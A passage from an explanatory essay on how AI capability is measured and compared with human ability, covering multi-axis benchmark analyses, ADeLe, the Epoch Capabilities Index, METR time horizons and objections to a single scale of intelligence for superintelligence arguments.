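| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading AI models in August 2026 |
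|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles and VPCT | Probably above average people and about level with skilled generalists, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, hazardous biology and chemistry, advanced maths | Above all nine groups |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks and freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
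| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Below people, but no recent model has taken the tests that best define this axis |

On one test of hazardous chemistry, people with doctorates in the subject scored 43 per cent and the best AI model scored 81 per cent. The lab points out that such tests reward recalling facts from across a whole field, and a working chemist knows only part of chemistry well. The result for science therefore doesn't mean that AI models were better scientists than any committee of experts.

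Four axes predict scores much better than one. The lab estimated the probability that each version of the analysis would give to scores not used to fit it, and added up the logarithms. The total was about 1,000 higher with four axes than with one, with a standard error of 33, and about 190 higher than with three. Much of the gain must come from better predictions of how AI models differ from one another, because so few of the scores come from people.

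The positions of the human groups are less certain. Only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, or about six scores per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes until the lab added two assumptions. It assumed that a company's new models tend to improve on its earlier ones. It also required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and committees to be at least as good as their members.

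Experts' lead over AI models on the fluid intelligence axis depends heavily on the assumption that experts can't be worse than generalists. The benchmarks that define this axis are two sets of abstract puzzles and VPCT, and the lab has no scores for experts or top performers on any of them.

Even with both assumptions, the ten final runs gave different results for people. Six gave the results in the table. The other four fitted the scores equally well but placed the leading AI models below the average person in fluid intelligence and close to overtaking every group at agentic tasks. So it is unclear from the data whether AI had passed the average person at abstract puzzles by August 2026. From the six runs, the lab projected that AI would reach experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. It made these projections before November 2026, when an AI model came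 close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks that define the fluid intelligence axis.

### Rating questions by what they demand

The four axes would have been different if the lab had picked other AI models or benchmarks. ADeLe, the method that describes AI models by 18 capabilities, instead starts from what each question demands. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a language model, to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They gave it written instructions for rating each question on 18 demands, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven of the demands are general skills, such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe. Five are areas of knowledge, and the last two are how unusual a question is and how long it takes. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those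 that a group of five researchers settled on for a sample of the questions.

The levels reflect how many people could meet a demand. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues took this pattern from education statistics and applied it to all the scales. They leave proper calibration to future work, so the scales match human performance only roughly.

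An AI model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half of the time, counting only questions whose demands on other scales are no higher. Ability therefore depends less on the choice of questions than an average score does. In the preprint of the same paper (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model answered 62 per cent of about 3,800 questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If the test had included 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, the average would have dropped below 40 per cent, but the ability would still have been 4.3.

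One profile is of a fairly small version of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model. Its ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning, and 4.2 in learning and abstraction. Developers presented all four benchmarks below as tests of reasoning, but the model's scores on them ranged from excellent to very poor.

| Benchmark | Main demands | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | Levels 2, 1 and 0 on the three reasoning scales | 90.5% |
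| OlymMATH Easy, competition maths | Less reasoning than the hard version | 61.8% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | Less reasoning again, but much more scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Levels of about 4 and sometimes 5 in reasoning | 13.3% |

The profile explains why the model would seem able to reason to someone who looked only at GSM8K, but not to someone who looked only at OlymMATH Hard. It also suggests that if the model's quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score should hardly change, because those questions require a level of only about 2. If it fell to 1, the score should drop sharply.

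Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict success on individual questions. For each of 15 language models, they trained a simple program on the demands of questions the model had already attempted. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success about 84 per cent of the time when it had trained on similar tasks, 81 per cent for tasks it had not seen and 75 per cent for new benchmarks. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks but lost more accuracy on new ones.

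These figures are scores on the ordering test, not the share of predictions that came true. A summary by the ADeLe Team reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, but that seems to be GPT-4o's ordering-test score on familiar tasks.

Separate scales help when people and AI models find different questions hard, because a question can be easy in one respect and hard in another. But within each scale, the levels that are harder for people must also be harder for the AI model. This was mostly true, since success fell as the demands rose, though least sharply for knowledge of social science. But the questions are all text, and few of them reach level 5. They leave out pictures, navigation and interaction, where AI has often done much worse than people.

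### Scoring AI on a human list of abilities

A more direct way to compare AI with people is to give it tests designed for people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The paper uses ten broad abilities adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the hierarchy of human abilities that most IQ tests now follow. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a system that matches a well-educated adult in all of them scores 100 per cent.

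| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One is to say whether a shopper who picks up a closed can of crisps knows that they are mouldy. The memory storage tasks include recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day or the plot of a film from last weekend. GPT-5's scores were very uneven, with full marks in maths and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult.

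The separate scores are more informative than the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, when a serious weakness can hold back everything else. Someone who can't keep the start of an argument in mind will struggle to follow it, however much they know. The lab's four-axis formula also lets a high ability offset a low one. A version that required every ability at once failed to produce a stable answer.

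Fourati proposes averaging over a range of formulas, from the ordinary average to ones that heavily penalise low scores. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent (an earlier figure for its total) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. One of these formulas is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Replacing the zero with 1 per cent instead, a difference no user of GPT-5 could have noticed, would have raised the geometric mean to 39.

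The stricter formulas also give odd results for people. Someone who had full marks in nine abilities but couldn't form new memories would score 90 on the ordinary average and 25 on Fourati's geometric mean. Fourati is right that the average hides a serious weakness, but replacing it means choosing how much each weakness should count, and the scores don't determine that.

A total score also doesn't show what kind of tasks a system fails. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems can have the same average when one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. A company choosing a system to answer customers' letters would want to know which one fails at the trivial tasks. Dhar and colleagues recommend measuring how success changes with difficulty, much as ADeLe does.

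The scale of Hendrycks and colleagues also stops at the human level. A system that could prove important new theorems would get the same 10 points for maths as GPT-5. The score measures how far, and in which areas, a system falls short of a well-educated adult, but not how far it exceeds one.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think comparisons like these go wrong when they treat the human mix of abilities as the natural one. They call typical human intelligence "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", with abilities far above the human level in some areas and far below it in others. A strange system can even have brilliant insights and make absurd mistakes in the same area. They treat familiarity as a matter of degree, with a dog's intelligence more familiar than an octopus's, and an octopus's more familiar than an AI system's.

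An AI system can resemble people in two ways. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as people do on tasks that require intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by similar mechanisms. A chatbot that writes an ordinary business letter is outwardly familiar. If it produces the letter by very different mechanisms from a person, it may also make very different mistakes.

From this, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence. Their example is image classifiers, programs that label the contents of pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet the program labels it completely wrong. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs don't really understand what they are labelling. In response, Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found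 that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. People make mistakes about optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people are unintelligent.

The ball puzzles and the chemistry questions show that tasks don't have the same order of difficulty for people and AI, so an AI model that fails at something a child can do may still outperform experts at something else. The critics' inference would work if the order were the same for everyone, because a system that failed an easy task would then be bound to fail the harder ones.

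IQ tests are informative about people because people who solve the puzzles well tend to be good at other things too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel both argue that the same correlations may not hold in a machine. A person who excels at maths can almost certainly remember what a friend said yesterday, but GPT-5 got full marks for maths and zero for storing memories. Comparisons between AI models have a similar problem. Dhar and colleagues found that models that scored higher on Chollet's abstract puzzles did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

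This argument is strongest when the evidence is a single result. Among language models, scores on one benchmark usually predict scores on others, so a high score is still some evidence of how a model compares with its rivals. Repeated failures of the same kind are much more informative than one strange error. A system that fails hundreds of varied memory tests has a poor memory, whatever else it can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's reasoning therefore supports broad testing and detailed profiles, and it doesn't imply that the abilities of strange systems are unknowable.

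They make the bolder forecast that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human and AI architectures differ, even over machines that are extremely capable at a wide range of academic tasks.

### How long do the gaps last?

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of how long such advantages last. ARC Prize launched it in March 2026 as the latest in Chollet's series of benchmarks. It puts test-takers in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every environment, while leading AI models scored under 1 per cent.

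Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

Progress on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, was also fast. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025. Fourati reports that a version of GPT-5 reached about 18 per cent later that year. Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, compared with 60 per cent for the average human test-taker.

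Given these results, a wide gap on one benchmark is poor evidence of a permanent limit. A gap can also partly reflect how researchers run the test. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 30 points higher with the adapted setup than with the standard one. Some of what looked like missing ability may have been a bad match between the model and the standard setup, although an adapted setup can also supply help that a person would not need.

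The results don't show that every gap will close as quickly. ARC Prize designs its benchmarks around tasks that people can do and current AI models can't, and it still found such tasks in March 2026. Companies also work hard on famous benchmarks. A weakness that nobody measures may last much longer, because developers have less reason to fix it and may not know it exists.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel could therefore still be right that people will keep some advantages, but they don't predict which ones. People's advantage at solving unfamiliar puzzles and games looked like one of the safest in early 2026, and it had largely disappeared by the end of the year.

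## Can we say how much more intelligent one system is than another?

The best AI score on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 rose at least 79-fold in eight months, but AI models did not necessarily become 79 times better at working out unfamiliar games. If ARC Prize had added enough easy games for the first models to score 20 per cent, the same progress would have looked like a fourfold improvement.

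Scores like these can rank models, but claims such as "ten times smarter" and "growing exponentially" are about amounts and need a different kind of scale.

### From order to quantity

Suppose someone heats a bath for three hours, testing it by hand at the start and after each hour, and it feels hotter every time. They could record this as 1, 2, 3, 4, which makes the warming look steady, or as 1, 10, 100, 1,000, which makes it look explosive. Both records would be correct, because numbers on an ordinal scale show only order.

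A Celsius thermometer gives an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful too. The step from 10°C to 20°C is half the step from 20°C to 40°C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 104. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero on both scales is set by convention. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale, on which multiples are also meaningful, because it starts at absolute zero. In kelvins, water at 20°C is 3.5 per cent hotter than water at 10°C.

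| Scale | What the numbers can show | A claim about intelligence that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | This model is more intelligent than that one |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | Progress was faster this year than last year |
| Ratio | Order, differences and multiples | This model is ten times as intelligent as that one |

Exponential growth in the strict sense, where a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, needs a ratio scale. An interval scale is enough for the related claim that each year's gain is a fixed multiple of the previous year's.

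Thermometers alone weren't enough to put temperature on such a scale. Mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm, so thermometers that agree at two fixed points disagree slightly in between. Scientists refined their instruments and theories together until thermodynamics gave them a reason to prefer one scale.

Gregory Lewis argued on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 August 2026 that existing measures can roughly order AI models but can't show how far apart they are (*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*).

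The psychologist Joel Michell had already challenged psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, on similar grounds. He objects that psychometricians assume these traits are quantities and build that assumption, which could be false, into their statistical methods. If people could only be ranked by reasoning ability, with no amounts of it to measure, the usual methods would still produce a precise number for each person.

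### Where IQ points come from

To calculate IQ scores from a classical test, for example, psychologists count each person's correct answers and rank everyone by that count. They then give each rank the score it would have if intelligence followed a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15.

| IQ | People in 10,000 who score higher |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 |
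| 115 | 1,587 |
| 130 | 228 |
| 145 | 13 |

The steps in the table are all 15 points only because IQ scores are fitted to a bell curve. Psychologists could instead have reported the percentage of people that each person outscores, which would keep the same order but give scores of 50, 84, 98 and 99.9, with steps of 34, 14 and 2. No discovery about minds shows that the step from 100 to 115 adds as much intelligence as the step from 130 to 145, and someone with an IQ of 150 is not 50 per cent smarter than average.

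This does little harm in most research. Lewis points out that common statistical methods still work reasonably well when a scale is somewhat stretched, and that researchers often want only an ordinal conclusion, for example that people with higher scores tend to do better at work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Modern IQ tests often use item response theory instead, and the Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar method to AI. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, Epoch AI explains, and can compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

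expected score = S(a × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- a is the benchmark's slope, which is high if a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score.
- S is the logistic curve, S(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). It turns 0 into 50 per cent, 2 into 88 per cent and −1 into 27 per cent.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88 per cent is about two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27 per cent is about one unit below it, so the two models are about three units apart. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They used a computer to search for the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduced these scores.

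Many sets of values fit equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The zero and the size of the unit are therefore conventions, as they are on the Celsius scale. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in the paper, but Epoch AI fixed the scale of the published index by setting GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

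The relative sizes of the gaps come from the choice of curve. Suppose that the score instead rises in a straight line, by 25 percentage points per unit, until it reaches 0 or 100 per cent. This line is as steep as the logistic curve is at its midpoint. Here are three models on one benchmark with a slope of 1:

| Model | Score | Units above difficulty, logistic curve | Units above difficulty, straight line |
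|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Q | 88% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| R | 99% | 4.6 | 2.0 |

The order is the same in both columns. R's lead over Q is almost as large as Q's lead over P with the logistic curve, but less than a fifth as large with the straight line.

We can't tell from the real scores which curve is right. Ho and colleagues tried both, and Lewis reports that they fitted almost equally well, explaining 86.4 and 86.8 per cent of the variance. He accepts that the choice makes little difference to the overall picture. The distortion in the table is larger than it would be in practice, because with dozens of benchmarks, most models score in the middle range on some of them, where the two curves nearly agree.

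He is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and slope. When scores on a new benchmark jump from 20 to 80 per cent in a year, models may have improved a lot, or the questions may all have been about equally hard, so that a small improvement was enough to solve most of them. The formula can separate these explanations only because it assumes the curve's shape. Mokken scaling, which drops this assumption, ranks models but does not measure how far apart they are.

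### Measuring AI in human working time

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tries to avoid abstract units. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

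1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and relies on estimates for some tasks.
2. The AI model attempts each task, typically six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The formula closely resembles Epoch's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

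chance of success = S(b × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's horizon and b is the slope. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.7 for each doubling of task length. It should complete 80 per cent of tasks that take people about 15 minutes, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks, 33 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works, and it doesn't mean the model can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR says the comparison is with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and the tasks are much tidier than most jobs. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the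 rest.

Time is measured on a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that one model's time horizon is twice another's. But that doesn't show that the first model is twice as capable.

### One release against all earlier progress

Lewis tests this by treating the horizon as a literal amount of capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes, an increase of 426. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that increase would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

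The same figures look much less dramatic on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step. Opus 4.6 was 1.3 doublings ahead of Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was 6.2 doublings ahead of GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes. That lead is nearly five times as large as Opus 4.6's lead over Opus 4.5.

The 719-minute figure is also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is so wide partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Lewis also finds that at 80 per cent reliability, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was only 40 per cent as large as all earlier gains combined. But his argument doesn't depend on this particular release, because any quantity that keeps doubling gains as much in the latest doubling as in its whole previous history.

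That also limits what the argument can prove. A savings account can gain more in its latest doubling than in all the years before, and nobody finds that absurd, because a pound is the same amount whenever it arrives. The conclusion about Opus 4.6 seems absurd only to someone who already has a sense of how large an advance each release was. The absurdity is still a fair argument against calling the horizon the natural unit of capability, since METR chose human time partly because people would find it intuitive. But someone who accepts the odd conclusion could keep the unit without contradicting any measurement.

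Lewis also prefers the logarithm because the time people need for a task seems to rise exponentially as it gets harder for them. He would need weeks with the textbooks to answer a question from a maths doctorate's qualifying exam. A doctoral student might need minutes or hours, but he doubts that the student is hundreds of times better at maths. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers at tasks taken from METR's own code.

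The straight line on Epoch's graph and the steep curve on METR's may therefore show the same progress in different units. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year on that scale, which corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in the time horizon each year.

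Doublings of the time a task takes humans aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling adds the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, though it rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

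### Is there a better unit?

Epoch defends its index as a linear scale. It says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about may not rise in proportion. But impressions don't always match the index. Lewis quotes figures from Ho and colleagues in which the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step feel smaller, or that they had too few scores for the oldest models. Either explanation could be true, but in either case impressions can't confirm that the scale is linear.

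The index's close relationship with the logarithm of the horizon is better evidence, as agreement between two kinds of thermometer would be. But it is weaker than it looks, because both measures use a logistic curve and include many software tasks. The relationship also gives no reason to prefer the logarithm to the horizon itself.

The Rasch model, a stricter form of item response theory, requires every question to have the same slope, which gives its unit of ability a definite meaning. With a slope of 1, one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every question, regardless of difficulty. In Epoch's model, slopes differ between benchmarks, so the same gain multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 7.4 on one with a slope of 2. The Rasch formula is essentially the one used for Elo ratings in chess, where a player has an expected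 score of about 64 per cent against any opponent rated 100 points lower.

This is a real interval scale, but it measures success at answering the questions. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, their odds of success are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, so the first pupil's odds are 2.25 times the second's. That doesn't show that the first pupil is 2.25 times as good at maths. Michell points out that if questions were so precise that everyone above a certain ability always passed and everyone below it always failed, the results would only rank people by ability. He finds it suspicious that an interval scale should disappear when measurement becomes perfect. Lewis offers a possible answer, that the chance element in people's successes may carry information about their ability, but this fails if the chance element is only noise.

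A Rasch-type model works well for METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's version outperformed their baseline, a simplified form of METR's method, at predicting results on tasks it had not been fitted to. Its ability estimates also matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. So METR's graph may be more accurate as a record of the odds of success on these software tasks than as a record of time. This gives more reason to treat equal distances on its logarithmic scale as equal steps than Lewis's argument suggests, though only for this kind of work.

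Others would measure what AI does for its users. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) trusts most benchmarks to rank models roughly but not to show how large an improvement is. She is more comfortable with quantities that have natural units, such as the time AI saves people, the profits AI agents earn, and METR's horizons. Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure, because twice the revenue is clearly twice as much of something people care about.

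But money and time saved depend on much more than the model. A slightly better footballer can earn many times more, because the winners take most of the prizes. Lewis notes that between 2025 and 2026 the longest horizons rose from about one hour to five, while METR's studies of programmers found effects ranging from a 20 per cent loss to a 20 per cent gain in productivity, with many caveats. Some of the benefit may have arrived later, as programmers learned to use the models. These measures can show how much AI is worth or how much work it speeds up, but neither has to be proportional to intelligence.

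### Order, gaps and acceleration

We can most safely say which of two models is more intelligent, at least when they are far apart. Ranking models also lets us compare some of the gaps between them. The gap between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 must be larger than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, because the first contains the second. But we can't tell from the ranking alone whether the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because neither contains the other.

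We can measure how many months one model is behind another using only a ranking of models by capability and their dates. If one company's model can do in October what a rival's could do in April, it is six months behind, and rescaling capability without changing the ranking doesn't alter that. Lizka recommends benchmarks for these comparisons and for tracking how quickly the cost of a given level of performance falls.

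We can safely say that one system's score is a multiple of another's if we state the unit. Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5, but even if the figure for Opus 4.5 was exact, the confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 13.5 times. Estimates of growth rates are more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If METR's testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would not change.

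Claims that progress is accelerating need more care, because rescaling can always turn a speed-up into steady progress. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year in the data of January 2026. Ho and colleagues found a similar change in April 2024, when annual gains on their index rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. Their method isn't very reliable, since it also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that had none.

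The two results may also share a cause other than faster progress. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Many of the newer benchmarks tested maths, coding and reasoning, where the new reasoning models were strongest. METR's measure similarly combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the apparent acceleration began at about the point where models moved from the first set to the second. Lewis calls his evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. He also points out that, because one curve is fitted to both sets, better results on short tasks can lower a model's time horizon. If the data were changed so that Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had failed, its horizon would fall by about a quarter, because the curve would be steeper and would cross 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

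EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's progress on an index called AECI, and thought AI had probably caused much of it. The figure applies only to that index, and outsiders can't easily check METR's explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

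METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. In late 2026, the exponential trend was therefore well supported for software tasks that a computer can check, but nobody had shown that judgement was improving at the same rate.

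## Does the case for superintelligence need intelligence to be one quantity?

AI can get better at software quickly while its judgement lags behind. If abilities improve at different rates like this, it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to become more intelligent than people overall. Several critics think arguments for superintelligence fail for this reason.

### The many-dimensions objection

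Kelly gives the best-known version in his essay on The Technium. He argues that if intelligence had a single dimension, we should be able to rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and nobody has evidence of such an order. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in most other ways. Kelly thinks that every mind has a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses, and that "smarter than humans" therefore has no meaning.

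The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes the same complaint in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. So does the philosopher Vincent Müller in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, where he objects that arguments like Bostrom's assume that all intelligent agents can be ranked in a single order. Without that order, there is no human level for a machine to pass, and the vertical axis of Bostrom's graph doesn't measure anything.

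Kelly also argues from engineering. Machines as a class can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Because designers face trade-offs, he expects a mind that does everything to do each thing worse than a specialised mind would. This is a more serious objection to the case for superintelligence than the number of dimensions, because it gives a reason to expect that people will always keep some advantages.

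### Being better without a single score

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He used the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of them, so they are better players than he is, however much running counts against throwing. This kind of dominance shows that "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning even if intelligence has many dimensions.

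Felten expects a long period in which machines lead in some respects and people in others, and his example doesn't show that any machine will dominate people. A reader's comment under the post adds that we know which skills a centre fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence. A machine could beat people at every ability on a list and still lack one that nobody had thought to include.

Kelly's argument about trade-offs is a better reply to Felten than Kelly's argument that intelligence has many dimensions. One top player may hit harder and another run faster, because each has one body and limited time to train. But such trade-offs hold between designs with similar resources. A modern phone is a compromise between dozens of functions, yet it is a better calculator, address book and alarm clock than the separate devices people bought in 1980. An AI model can also pass a chess position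 to a specialised chess program. Trade-offs will probably make the best AI systems differ from one another, but they don't prevent a system with far greater resources from overtaking people at everything.

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that intelligence isn't a simple scalar and that gains in it may not always bring gains in power. They reply that people are far beyond chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and that a similar gap could open between machines and people.

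People aren't better than chimpanzees at every mental task. AGI Friday's newsletter post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, which defends the same reply, concedes that chimpanzees may be smarter in very specific ways. It argues that these advantages stopped mattering once people could irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and that chimpanzees now survive because people let them. In tests, young children outdid chimpanzees only on social problems. Much of the human advantage may therefore come from a few abilities, such as learning from others, that let people build up knowledge over generations. A machine might likewise gain a decisive advantage without being the best at everything. We can't infer from this comparison whether engineers will build such a machine.

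AGI Friday also quotes a spoof paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which applies the objection to size. "Larger than a human" could refer to height, weight or volume, and people vary in all of them, so by Kelly's reasoning no machine could be larger than a person, yet a cargo ship obviously is. The parody shows that a comparison can make sense without an agreed measure, but it makes the case for superintelligence look easier than it is. Measures of size are linked by geometry, so an object that doubles in every direction has eight times the volume. Nothing similar guarantees that a machine that improves at algebra will also improve at comforting a child. A python may be longer than a person but lighter, so whether it is larger depends on the measure. AI in 2026 is more like the python than the ship, because it outperforms people at some tasks but not others.

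The newsletter proposes declaring AGI only when nobody can identify a way in which AI is less capable than people. Kenny Easwaran, who helped to develop the argument, doubts that this will ever happen. He thinks that AI systems will always do some things that look incredibly dumb, however skilled they become. They may learn to avoid their weak points, as people learn to turn on the light before entering a dark room, but he thinks a system that attempts something really big will run into some of them. He thinks the danger to humanity remains, but that it will look stranger than a machine that smoothly solves every problem.

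Bostrom's definition allows for such weaknesses because it covers only "virtually all" domains of interest. But whether a machine meets the definition can depend on how people divide up the domains. If social skill is one entry in a list of 20, a machine that fails at dealing with people falls short in one domain. If the list splits social skill into ten entries, such as teaching, negotiating and comforting, the same machine falls short in 10 of 29. The way the domains are divided matters less as the weaknesses become fewer and narrower.

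The objection therefore fails against the definition of superintelligence but succeeds against the graph, because none of these replies gives a quantity to plot on the vertical axis. An argument that machines will far surpass people needs some other way to describe their progress.

### Chalmers's argument from particular abilities

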